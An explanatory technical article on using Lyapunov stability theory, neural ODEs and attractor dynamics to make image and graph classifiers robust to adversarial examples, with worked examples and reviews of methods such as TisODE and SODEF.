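# Lyapunov stability of deep classifiers: proving that a trained network has stable equilibria around its data

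## Stability, attraction and adversarial examples: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep classifier does this with a neural network made of many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Lyapunov stability is a much older idea from the mathematics of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set it out in an 1892 thesis, and during the Cold War engineers adopted it to show that aerospace guidance systems would settle down after a disturbance.

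Since about 2017 researchers have tried to use stability theory to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. They treat an input's passage through a network as motion and try to create equilibria to which nearby states return. If this works, a small change to the input dies out as it passes through the network, and the label stays the same. Researchers pursue this approach because they can sometimes prove stability, whereas most defenses are supported only by tests.

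### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that x + r is still a valid image and the classifier labels it l. They could only solve this approximately, but they still found a barely visible change of this kind for every network and every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

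Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits became hard to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes computed against a particular network, with a typical size of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out, so depth is not the cause.

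To prove anything about such changes, one must first define which ones count. The usual threat model, or definition of what an attacker may do, is norm-bounded, which means the attacker may replace x by any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each pixel value to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. A rotated photograph usually lies far outside this limit, so a norm-bounded guarantee does not cover it.

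In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier ε-robust at x if it gives every permitted x′ the same label as x. The certified radius of x is a size of change up to which the label provably stays the same. Neither definition requires the label to be correct, so a classifier that confidently mislabels x can provably give the same wrong label to every permitted x′.

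Ideally one would report the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and at which it is also ε-robust. That figure is generally out of reach. Deciding ε-robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones alone), so the cost can explode as the network grows. Researchers therefore bracket the true figure. They attack every test input and count the ones that keep the correct label, which gives the robust accuracy. It is an upper bound, because a better attack might break more of them. Or they try to prove ε-robustness input by input and count the successes, which gives the certified accuracy. It is a lower bound, because a proof can fail, or run out of time, on an input that is in fact safe. (Usage varies: Brau and colleagues give the name "robust accuracy" to the true figure.)

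The bracket can be narrow, or so wide that it is nearly useless. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. One had adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. The other had certified training, which lowers a provable bound on the worst-case error.

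| Training | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy lies within a range less than one percentage point wide, while the first's could be almost anything up to 42%. The entry "about 0%" means that a leading verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This shows that the first network is hard to analyse, but not how easy it is to fool, and it may well be the more robust of the two. Making the second network's robustness provable lowered its ordinary accuracy by almost twenty percentage points.

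Robust accuracy can also mislead because some defences make the attacker's calculations fail without removing the adversarial examples, a fault called gradient masking. Researchers therefore want proofs of robustness, preferably ones that need less computation than a search through each input's neighbourhood. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that two verifiers took on average about 120 and 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, even on networks that had undergone certified training. A stability argument would instead establish a property of the network's internal motion that covers many inputs at once.

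### How a network comes to have a motion

The link runs through residual networks, a type of deep network in which each layer adds a correction to the current state instead of replacing it:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k), θ(k))

Here h(k) is the hidden state after k layers, a list of numbers, and θ(k) stands for the weights of the next layer. Numerical analysts recognise the formula at once. To follow a differential equation dh/dt = f by Euler's method, one starts from the present state, computes the direction of motion and takes a short step Δt in that direction: h(t + Δt) = h(t) + Δt · f. A residual network does the same with Δt = 1. With more layers and shorter steps, the jumps from layer to layer merge in the limit into a continuous path that obeys

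dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ)

A network that works this way is called a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). It evolves a starting state for a set integration time T and reads the output from h(T).

Several groups drew consequences from this around the same time. E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, recast supervised learning as a control problem. The weights are the control signal, and training looks for a signal that moves inputs to where a simple linear model can predict the output. He noted that this control problem is unusual because one signal has to work for many starting points at once. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, asked when the motion is stable and tied instability directly to adversarial attacks: if the dynamics magnify small differences, a small change to the input can lead to a wrong label. Chen,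 Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the fixed list of layers with a differential equation solved by a standard numerical solver, so a classifier could now be the kind of system that control theorists had studied for a century. On MNIST, their version had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for a similar residual network.

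The classifiers studied in stability research usually have three parts. An ordinary network, the feature extractor, turns the input x into a starting state z(0). The neural ODE moves the state from z(0) to z(T). A final layer, often linear, converts z(T) into class scores. Much of the stability theory assumes that f depends on the state but not on time, so the equation is dz/dt = f(z).

### Equilibria and grades of stability

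An equilibrium is a state q where f(q) = 0, so a trajectory that starts at q stays there. Stability describes how trajectories that start near q behave, and it can be weaker or stronger.

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if states that start close enough to it stay close forever. Formally, for every distance ρ > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that ‖z(0) − q‖ < δ implies ‖z(t) − q‖ < ρ at all later times. This property alone gives a classifier little protection. If f is zero everywhere, for example, every state is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, but any disturbance of the starting state reaches the final layer at full size. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that a network can satisfy the conditions of an earlier defence without being robust at all.

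What a defence needs is asymptotic stability: the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, and nearby states also converge to it as time goes on. Exponential stability adds a speed. There are positive constants C and κ such that

‖z(t) − q‖ ≤ C · ‖z(0) − q‖ · e^(−κt)

for all starting states near q. The speed matters because a real network stops at time T, and convergence that would take until 100T does nothing for a label read at T.

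Machine learning researchers use these terms more loosely. Kang and colleagues call an equilibrium "Lyapunov-stable" when it meets a condition that makes it exponentially stable, and many later papers use the term the same way. Readers therefore have to check which property the term refers to in a given paper.

The region of attraction of q is the set of starting states that converge to q. If q is asymptotically stable, this region contains a ball around q, but the definition sets no minimum size for the ball. Robustness depends on the region's size, because a classifier whose equilibria attract only states within a millionth of a unit is asymptotically stable but has no useful protection against adversarial perturbations.

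### Two classical tests

Lyapunov's theory offers two ways to prove that an equilibrium is stable. The simpler one uses the Jacobian, the matrix J of first derivatives of f at q. Close to q, a small displacement u follows du/dt ≈ J·u, a linear equation whose solutions grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ runs over the eigenvalues of J. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements shrink and q is exponentially stable. If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, q is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive. For a map applied repeatedly, the corresponding condition for exponential stability is that every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1.

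The Jacobian test is mechanical but purely local, so it doesn't measure the size of the region of attraction. For example, in the equation dz/dt = −z + z³/r², with r > 0, the Jacobian at the equilibrium 0 is −1 for every r. The region of attraction, however, is the interval from −r to r, and states beyond it diverge to infinity. The test therefore gives the same result for r = 1,000 and r = 0.001.

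Having negative eigenvalues everywhere is also bad for a classifier. Haber and Ruthotto ran three small residual networks, each with ten identical layers and a two-dimensional state, that differed only in the eigenvalues of their weight matrix. With eigenvalues of +2, two nearby points, (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), moved away in opposite directions. With eigenvalues of −2, the network was stable, but every point moved toward the origin and the differences between inputs shrank toward zero. The final layer needs those differences to tell classes apart, so a deep enough version of this network could not classify anything. Purely imaginary eigenvalues gave a rotation that preserved distances.

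The other test provides the region that the Jacobian does not. It requires a Lyapunov function, which is a function V of the state with V(q) = 0 and, for every other z in at least some area around q, V(z) > 0 and ∇V(z) · f(z) < 0. The last condition means that V decreases as the state moves, since ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. In a mechanical system with friction, energy serves as V, and the system comes to rest where the energy is lowest.

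We can find part of the region of attraction using a sublevel set, the set of states where V is at most some value c. Suppose this set is bounded and lies wholly inside the area where V decreases. A trajectory that starts in the set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c, so the set is forward invariant. Because V decreases everywhere in the set except at q, the trajectory converges to q. The whole sublevel set therefore lies inside the region of attraction. A stricter inequality, ∇V · f ≤ −κV, ensures that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022) built the training method in *LyaNet* on this inequality. They stressed that checking it state by state, without following any trajectory, is enough to establish global convergence.

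V can be hard to find. For a stable linear system, a quadratic function always works and can be computed with linear algebra. For a nonlinear system, an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function under mild conditions, but there is no general method for writing it down. A poorly chosen V may also prove stability over only a small part of the true region of attraction.

### A classifier with one neuron

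A neural ODE with a single neuron is enough to show all of this at work:

dz/dt = −z + tanh(2z)

The state z is one number. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The input is the starting state z(0), and the final layer assigns class A if z(T) is positive and class B if it is negative.

Equilibria are the solutions of z = tanh(2z). There are three of them: 0, about +0.9575 and about −0.9575. The Jacobian is the derivative −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2z)), and at an equilibrium, where tanh(2z) equals z, it simplifies to 1 − 2z². At 0 it is +1, so 0 is unstable. At the two outer equilibria it is 1 − 2 × 0.9168, or about −0.83, so both are exponentially stable. (A residual network that imitates this equation in Euler steps inherits the stability only if its steps are shorter than about 2.4. With longer ones the state overshoots the equilibrium by more each time.)

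To estimate the region of attraction, let q = 0.9575 and V(z) = (z − q)². The rate of change of V is 2(z − q)(−z + tanh(2z)). Between 0 and q the first bracket is negative and the second is positive, and above q the signs are reversed, so V decreases at every positive z other than q. The sublevel sets of V are intervals centred on q, and they exclude 0 if they extend less than 0.9575 to either side. This proves that every starting state strictly between 0 and about 1.915 converges to q. The true region of attraction is larger, since every positive number flows to q. For example, z = 3 converges to q, but no sublevel set of V shows this, because any interval centred on q that contains 3 also contains negative numbers. By symmetry, all negative numbers flow to −0.9575.

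The system classifies most inputs as its designers would want. If a clean input is at 0.7 and an altered version is at 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.03 after 2.8 units of time, and both are near q. But if a clean input at 0.01 is altered to −0.01, the two trajectories move toward opposite equilibria. After about seven units of time they are at 0.9 and −0.9, so the initial difference of 0.02 has grown by a factor of 90.

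Making the equilibria more stable would not increase the radius that can be certified. Multiplying the right-hand side by ten changes the Jacobian at ±0.9575 to about −8.3, so states converge ten times as fast. States near 0 also move apart ten times as fast. The boundary between the classes stays at 0, so the largest radius anyone could certify for an input z(0) is still its distance |z(0)| from that boundary.

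Any neural ODE that sorts its states among several stable equilibria has a fragile strip like the one in the example. The equilibria's regions of attraction never overlap, and each is an open set, meaning that it also contains all states close enough to any of its points. Two or more such sets cannot fill a connected space, so some states belong to none of them. Near the boundary between regions, tiny changes decide where a state ends up. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, mapped this boundary in trained two-dimensional classifiers by measuring the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate up to a given time. In the one-neuron system, this rate is +1 at the state 0 and −0.83 at the stable equilibria. Their networks also had a ridge of high values between the two classes.

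A defence by stability can therefore only try to keep real inputs well away from the boundary, not remove it. For the defence to work, the feature extractor must not move a slightly altered image across the boundary before the dynamics begin, and the final layer must separate the classes in the same places as the dynamics do. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier methods often failed to meet this last condition because they imposed stability on regions that did not match the classifier's decision boundaries.

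Ordinary training gives no reason to expect stable equilibria, because it rewards the correct label at time T regardless of how the state gets there. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues plotted the flow of a standard neural ODE on a two-dimensional toy task, next to that of an identical model trained for stability. The two models had almost the same accuracy, but in the standard model some of the flow near the starting states pointed toward the wrong class, while in the other all of it led to the right one. Researchers who want stable equilibria have to design for them. They also have to decide what should be an equilibrium, because asymptotically stable equilibria are isolated and so cannot include every point in a continuous range of inputs.

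Near a stable equilibrium the dynamics weaken a disturbance, which Kang and colleagues say "works like a noise filter". The hope is that this effect will protect a classifier from altered images. If the feature extractor maps a clean image and an altered copy to starting states in the same region of attraction, both states move toward the same equilibrium. If T is long enough, the final layer then receives almost the same numbers for both, and the altered image gets the same label as the clean one.

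## Deciding what must be stable, and against which change

An ordinary feedforward classifier has no equilibria because it applies each layer once and stops. Its layers usually have different weights and often different sizes, so there is no single rule to apply repeatedly to see whether the state settles. To prove such a classifier stable, one must first define a dynamical system by choosing a state, a rule for how it changes, and where the input enters. The last choice matters because an attacker changes the input, and a stability proof covers the attack only if it covers changes where the input enters.

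### Four systems to choose from

The neural ODEs described so far take the input as their starting state, usually after a feature extractor has processed it. The rule dz/dt = f(z) is the same for every image, so the equilibria are too, and the image only sets where the trajectory begins. Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)*, build a stable equilibrium for each class into the model before training, and the label is the equilibrium that the trajectory approaches. This removes the risk that the final layer's class boundaries differ from those of the dynamics.

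Other designs keep the input in the equation throughout. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, classify images with dη/dt = f(η, x), where the state η is a list of class probabilities and the image x acts on it at every moment. Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-Net*, do the same in discrete steps. Writing z for the state and x for the input, their rule is

z(k+1) = z(k) + h · σ(A·z(k) + B·x + b), with z(0) = 0

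The matrices A and B are the same at every step, h is the step length, and σ is a standard nonlinearity such as tanh. Here the starting state contains no information about the image.

A deep equilibrium model computes its output from a state z* that solves z* = g(z*, x) for a single layer g. This equation defines an equilibrium but doesn't specify how the state changes over time. A general equation solver may find a z* even if repeatedly applying g from a nearby state would move away from it, so z* can only be called stable with respect to a specified iteration.

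The remaining option is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its output has the same format as its input, so one can feed the output back in repeatedly. The input is again the starting state.

| System | Where the input x enters | What a small change to x alters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, dz/dt = f(z) | Starting state | The start of the trajectory |
| Driven dynamics, dz/dt = f(z, x) | The rule, at every moment | The equilibria themselves |
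| Deep equilibrium model, z* = g(z*, x) | The equation for the fixed point | The fixed point |
| Iterated autoencoder, z(k+1) = F(z(k)) | Starting state | The start of the sequence |

### Stability in the state and sensitivity to the input

A one-line system with a driving input shows how far apart these two properties can be:

dz/dt = −z + 100x

In the system dz/dt = 100x − z, the only equilibrium for a fixed x is z = 100x. The Jacobian with respect to z is −1, and every starting state converges to the equilibrium at the rate e^(−t). If an attacker adds 0.01 to x, the equilibrium moves by 1 and the state follows it. Two runs from the same starting state, one with x and one with x + 0.01, are 1 − e^(−t) apart at time t, which is 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.99 after five. Running this system for longer therefore makes the attack more effective, whereas in a neural ODE whose input is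 only the starting state, a longer run near a stable equilibrium makes it less effective.

Control theorists handle driven systems with a separate notion, input-to-state stability. It requires a bound of the form

‖z(t)‖ ≤ β(‖z(0)‖, t) + γ(‖x‖)

Here β fades to zero over time, and γ, the gain, limits the lasting effect of an input of a given size. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the gain of a linear system dz/dt = Az + Bx as ‖B‖ times the integral of ‖e^(sA)‖ over all s ≥ 0, which in the example is 100 × 1 = 100. The example is therefore input-to-state stable, but that alone is not enough to guarantee a label. Sontag is explicit that the theory concerns whether a gain exists, not what its value is. Guaranteeing a classifier's label requires the value, and also a bound on the distance between two trajectories with slightly different inputs. The definition above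 only bounds the distance from zero. The two bounds coincide for linear systems but may differ for nonlinear ones.

If the classifier reads its label from the equilibrium, one can instead bound the map from x to z*(x). Differentiating f(z*(x), x) = 0 gives

dz*/dx = −(∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · (∂f/∂x)

The factor ∂f/∂x measures how strongly the input changes the dynamics, and the inverse of ∂f/∂z measures how weakly the dynamics return the state to equilibrium. The Jacobian test from the previous section checks only the signs of the real parts of the eigenvalues of ∂f/∂z. An eigenvalue of −0.001 therefore passes, even though a change in f along its eigenvector moves the equilibrium by a thousand times the size of that change.

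Ciccone and colleagues prove a bound of the required kind for their tanh networks. A change w in the input shifts the state in the long run by at most h‖B‖/(1 − ρ) · ‖w‖, where ρ < 1 is the factor by which each step contracts distances. For the 100x example, Euler steps of length h < 1 give ρ = 1 − h, and the formula again yields 100. The stability condition in *NAIS-Net* restricts A but not B, so the paper's remark that a small input change cannot lead to a very different steady state holds only when the gain is small.

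Huang and colleagues put the sensitivity to x into the stability condition itself. They want a set S = {V ≤ c} to stay forward invariant under every input change of size up to ε, and they prove that it does if, at every state on the boundary of S,

∇V · f(η, x) ≤ −ε · L_V · L_f

Here L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f is that of f with respect to x. In the 100x example, with V = |z − 100x| and an interval of radius r around the equilibrium, the condition becomes −r ≤ −0.01 × 1 × 100, so r must be at least 1.

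Designs that use the input as the starting state have the same problem, because the feature extractor can magnify a small change in the input. Suppose an extractor computes z(0) = 100x and passes it to the one-neuron classifier of the previous section. An input of 0.004 gives a starting state of 0.4, which flows to the equilibrium of class A. Lowering the input by 0.01 changes the starting state to −0.6, which flows just as reliably to the equilibrium of class B.

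### Equilibria at the data points

The most direct goal is to make every data point a stable equilibrium, so that an altered copy returns to the original. This is always possible for finitely many points. Kang and colleagues show that, for any distinct points z₁, …, z_k and any matrices A₁, …, A_k, some continuously differentiable f is zero at every z_i and has Jacobian A_i there. The result follows from Whitney's extension theorem, which extends a function with suitable values and derivatives on a closed set to the whole space. If every A_i is minus the identity, all k points are exponentially stable, even if they make up an entire training set.

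The construction gives no minimum size for the regions of attraction. Two equilibria a distance d apart cannot both attract balls of radius greater than d/2, so a denser data set leaves less room for each point. Luo and colleagues also object that this goal is stricter than classification requires, because a disturbed image only has to reach its own class, not its clean original.

Autoencoders can reach the same goal without a stability term in their training. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small photographs until its reconstruction error was below 10⁻⁸, making each photograph almost exactly a fixed point. They found that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each photograph had absolute value below 1, which makes every photograph an attractor. They then covered parts of the photographs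 with noise or coloured squares and applied the network repeatedly. This often restored the originals, at a rate well above chance even with half the image corrupted. Some corrupted images converged to a different, similar-looking training photograph.

Fitting the data exactly does not by itself produce attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that infinitely many weight settings reproduce a training example without making it an attractor. Training tends to produce settings that do make it an attractor, and more so in larger networks. Of 100 handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons stored none as attractors, one with 11 such layers stored 24, and one with 31 stored 99. Their proof that training creates an attractor covers only networks trained on a single example from special starting weights. In one worked example with two hidden neurons, the largest eigenvalue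 is 0.263.

Later work makes the phenomenon look less dependable. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) finds that when very wide networks are trained on several examples, whether attractors form depends on the examples' norms, so the single-example case does not explain the general one. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), Fumero, Moschella and colleagues iterated 30 autoencoders in their latent spaces, which had 2 to 512 dimensions. Networks with 2 to 16 dimensions tended to have attractors that resembled training images. With more dimensions, the attractors resembled them less and the networks reconstructed new images better. Attractors also changed during training. One digit autoencoder began with a single attractor, went through a phase of memorising, and then acquired more varied attractors as its test error fell.

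Attractors depend on the iteration as well as the network. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for their attractors by repeatedly adding noise and removing it. Adding full noise would erase the state, so each cycle would produce an unrelated image. With partial noise, intermediate amounts uncover memorised logos and web templates, and larger amounts uncover richer images.

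A classifier could give each input the label of the training example that the input converges to. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their network's recovery rate closely matched that of picking the nearest training image, so such a classifier might behave much like a nearest-neighbour search. But they corrupted the images at random and did not search for the smallest change that sends an image to the wrong attractor.

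### Why a continuum of inputs needs a weaker goal

A classifier also has to handle inputs outside its training set, where the goal of a stable equilibrium at every point can't be met. Kang and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts. They prove that if the features fill an open set with a continuous probability distribution, no continuous f can make almost every point a stable equilibrium.

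Suppose f is zero at almost every point of the open set but not at some point z₀ in it. Because f is continuous, it is nonzero throughout a small ball around z₀. That ball has positive probability, which contradicts the assumption. So f is zero on the whole open set. Since f is constant there, its Jacobian is the zero matrix at every point of the set, and all the eigenvalues are zero.

The difficulty remains even if the features form only a curve or surface in the state space. If f is zero everywhere on a curve, its derivative along the curve is also zero, so the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue at every point of the curve. A disturbance along the curve then never dies out.

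### One attractor per class, or a set that states cannot leave

A natural replacement is one attractor per class. Kang and colleagues show that this is compatible with nearly stationary features if the classes occupy separate regions E_l and the distribution meets mild conditions. They pick a point z_l in each region and set f(z) = −β(z − z_l) there, with β > 0. This makes each z_l a stable equilibrium, and the speed ‖f‖ can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small β.

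A small β means slow convergence. With β = 0.01 and an integration time of 5, a disturbance keeps 95% of its size. The construction also does not guarantee that the whole class converges to z_l. If E_l is not convex, the straight path from a feature to z_l may leave E_l, where the formula does not control f.

Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, fix the location of each class's equilibrium exactly. Their dynamics are

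dz/dt = −z + A₁ · σ(A₂z + b₂) + b₁

Requiring the right-hand side to be zero at the chosen points gives linear equations for A₁ once the other parameters are fixed. If the hidden layer has more neurons than there are classes, these equations generally have infinitely many solutions. The team writes A₁ as one particular solution plus a free matrix W multiplied by a projection that cancels W's effect at the chosen points. Training can then change W without moving the equilibria. Even with this restriction, the model can approximate any continuous velocity field on bounded regions that is zero at those points.

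W does affect the Jacobian, however, so the construction guarantees that the equilibria exist but not that they are stable. Pacifico and colleagues report that ordinary training on the labels made them stable even when they were initially unstable in every direction. Because this result is experimental, anyone relying on it has to check the eigenvalues of each trained model. The classifiers were about as accurate as standard networks with the same number of parameters. They needed more computation, but one can inspect their equilibria and regions of attraction directly.

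A different goal doesn't involve equilibria and requires only that correctly labelled states stay correctly labelled. For an image of class y, Huang and colleagues take S to be the set of states in which y has the highest probability. Their function V is 1 minus the difference between the probability of y and that of the most probable other class, so it is 0 when y has all the probability and 1 on the decision boundary. If V decreases everywhere on that boundary, S is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory in S stays there. Two images of the same class may end in different states, as long as y remains the most probable class in both. Forward invariance doesn't guarantee that a trajectory enters S, so a proof of correct labelling must also show that the state starts in S or reaches it.

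This goal suits systems in which the input drives the dynamics. If the dynamics f(η) are the same for every image, a flow that points into the set for class A at its boundary with class B points out of the set for B, so it cannot push trajectories back into both sets. With f(η, x), the flow at the same state η can point toward A for one image and toward B for another. The classification is still sensitive to the input, because somewhere between an image of A and an image of B, a small change in x changes the label.

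### Stable dynamics that give no protection

Some systems satisfy a stability condition but are useless as defences. Zero dynamics are one example, and the proof above shows that requiring an equilibrium at every point of an open set forces the dynamics to be zero there. At the other extreme, a single equilibrium that attracts every state removes the information about the image along with the disturbance.

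Ciccone and colleagues observed the second failure in training. They compared their network, which receives the input at every step, with a residual network that met the same stability condition but received the input only at the start. Only their network was able to learn. They explain this by saying that a convergent system without a driving input has just one fixed point or one cycle. This is wrong in general, since the one-neuron classifier has two stable equilibria, but it is true of systems that contract all distances everywhere.

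Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue from such systems that Lyapunov stability alone does not imply adversarial robustness. They study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. Their example is

dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −5z₂

Every state converges to the origin, but the second coordinate shrinks much faster than the first. Suppose a linear final layer assigns class 1 when z₂ is greater than z₁. A clean input that starts at (0, 1) stays in class 1 forever. An altered input that starts at (0.01, 1) is also in class 1 at first, but changes to class 2 after about 1.15 units of time. By then, the stable dynamics have shrunk the distance between the two trajectories from 0.01 to about 0.003, but they have shrunk the clean input's lead for the correct class, z₂ − z₁, far more, from 1 to the same 0.003.

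The example shows that a stable classifier can be fragile, not that stable classifiers usually are. Zhao and colleagues note that separate equilibria for separate classes avoid this collapse. They also describe a complication specific to graphs, where an attacker can change f itself by adding or removing connections. Lyapunov stability concerns a fixed f. Structural stability concerns changes to f, and means that small changes preserve the overall pattern of trajectories. A network can have both properties and still fail. In some settings GRAND, a graph network modelled on heat diffusion, keeps its single global equilibrium when connections change, but still draws all classes together.

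Their own proposal is a network that conserves an energy, as a frictionless pendulum does. Under the attacks they tried, energy conservation combined with Lyapunov stability improved robustness the most. Dynamics of this type preserve volume in the state space, so a ball of starting states can never shrink to a point. No equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable, and convergence to an equilibrium cannot explain the improved robustness.

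### What a precise claim must state

"The classifier is Lyapunov stable" is too vague to prove or refute. A claim that someone can check specifies:

- the system, including the step length or solver if the computer runs a discrete version, and whether the same f applies to every input;
- the state space, since a distance of 0.1 means different things for pixels, extracted features and class probabilities;
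- the location of the perturbation, which may be the input image, the starting state, a constant in the dynamics or the rule itself, together with its norm and maximum size;
- the region of states and inputs that the claim covers, and whether states in it converge to a point or merely remain in a set;
- the time horizon, because a label read at time T needs a bound at T, and a trajectory that is correct at T may leave the correct set just afterwards.

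For dz/dt = −z + 100x, a claim with all of these parts would be that, for every real starting state and every constant input x, changing x by at most 0.01 changes z(t) by less than 1 at every time t ≥ 0.

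## Training features to sit at stable equilibria

One way to give a classifier stable equilibria is to keep its usual parts and add penalties to the training loss. The penalties apply at the features, which are the starting states z(0) that the feature extractor produces from training images. They train the dynamics to hold each feature still and pull nearby states toward it. Kang and colleagues built the best-known method of this kind, SODEF (short for "stable neural ODE for defending against adversarial attacks"). An earlier method, TisODE, trained the dynamics only to hold states still.

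### TisODE: standing still after the label is read

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, first compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of similar size. They trained both on MNIST digits, with and without added noise, then attacked them with FGSM, which changes every pixel by ε in one step along the sign of the loss gradient. At ε = 0.3 the neural ODE trained with noise kept 71.5% accuracy and the convolutional network 54.2%.

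They attributed the difference to the fact that two trajectories of the same differential equation never meet. On a line, a disturbed trajectory therefore stays between the trajectories that start on either side of it. This explanation is weak because in two or more dimensions a trajectory can pass around its neighbours, and even on a line the neighbours can move far apart. In the one-neuron classifier, for example, a difference of 0.02 grows 90-fold even though no trajectories cross.

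To limit such growth, TisODE makes f independent of time and adds a penalty for movement after the label has been read at time T:

L = ‖ ∫ |f(z(t))| dt ‖, integrated from T to 2T

Suppose a disturbance moves the starting state to a point that the clean trajectory would reach at time T′. Because f doesn't depend on time, the disturbed trajectory follows the clean one, T′ ahead of it. At time T it is where the clean trajectory will be at T + T′, so if the clean trajectory barely moves between T and 2T, the two outputs nearly agree. But this argument covers only disturbances that land on the clean trajectory, and in an n-dimensional state space an attacker can also move the state in n − 1 other directions.

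TisODE is also the earlier defence that Kang and colleagues criticise by pointing out that zero dynamics meet its conditions but reduce the layer to an identity map. Its measured gains were modest, raising the neural ODE's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.7% under FGSM and from 13.0% to 13.2% under PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small gradient steps. When Kang and colleagues trained TisODE without noisy images, its accuracy under these attacks was 45.9% and 0.4%. Their networks and solver also differed, but training on noisy images probably accounts for much of the original robustness. Yan and colleagues computed no region of attraction.

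### SODEF's fixed final layer

SODEF has the usual three parts, but the weights of its final layer never change. This layer holds one unit vector v_l per class, and the score of class l is v_l · z(T), so the predicted class is the one whose vector is most closely aligned with the output z(T).

Kang and colleagues choose these vectors to point as far apart as possible, because two equilibria that lie close together can each attract only a small region. Let a be the largest cosine between any two of k unit vectors. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

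0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² ≤ k + k(k − 1)a

which gives a ≥ 1/(1 − k). The bound is reached when every pair has exactly this cosine. Two vectors then point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten, as for CIFAR-10, are about 96° apart. An eigendecomposition of the k × k matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/(1 − k) elsewhere yields such vectors, provided the state has at least k dimensions. The designer does this once, before training.

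The layer encourages separation but doesn't guarantee it. Training rewards an output for pointing closer to the direction of v_l, without placing an equilibrium at v_l. Cosine also measures angle rather than distance, so two outputs can be 96° apart and still be close together. If both have length 0.01, the distance between them is only 0.015.

### Three conditions on the dynamics

Because a continuum of features can't all be stable equilibria, Kang and colleagues ask only that each feature lie near one. Write J for the Jacobian of f at a feature z(0), and J_ij for its entries. Their conditions, each an average over the data, are:

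- the speed ‖f(z(0))‖ is below a small constant;
- every diagonal entry J_ii is negative;
- in every row, |J_ii| is larger than the sum of |J_ij| over all j ≠ i, a property called strict diagonal dominance.

The last two conditions replace an eigenvalue computation. Take an eigenvalue λ of J with eigenvector v, and let i be the coordinate in which v is largest in absolute value. Row i of the equation Jv = λv gives

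(λ − J_ii) · v_i = Σ J_ij · v_j, summed over j ≠ i

Dividing by v_i shows that the distance from λ to J_ii is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. If J_ii is negative and its absolute value exceeds that sum, λ has a negative real part. A matrix that meets both conditions in every row therefore passes the Jacobian test. The time needed to compute eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, and training would have to repeat the computation for every image. Once the Jacobian is known, checking dominance takes only additions and absolute values.

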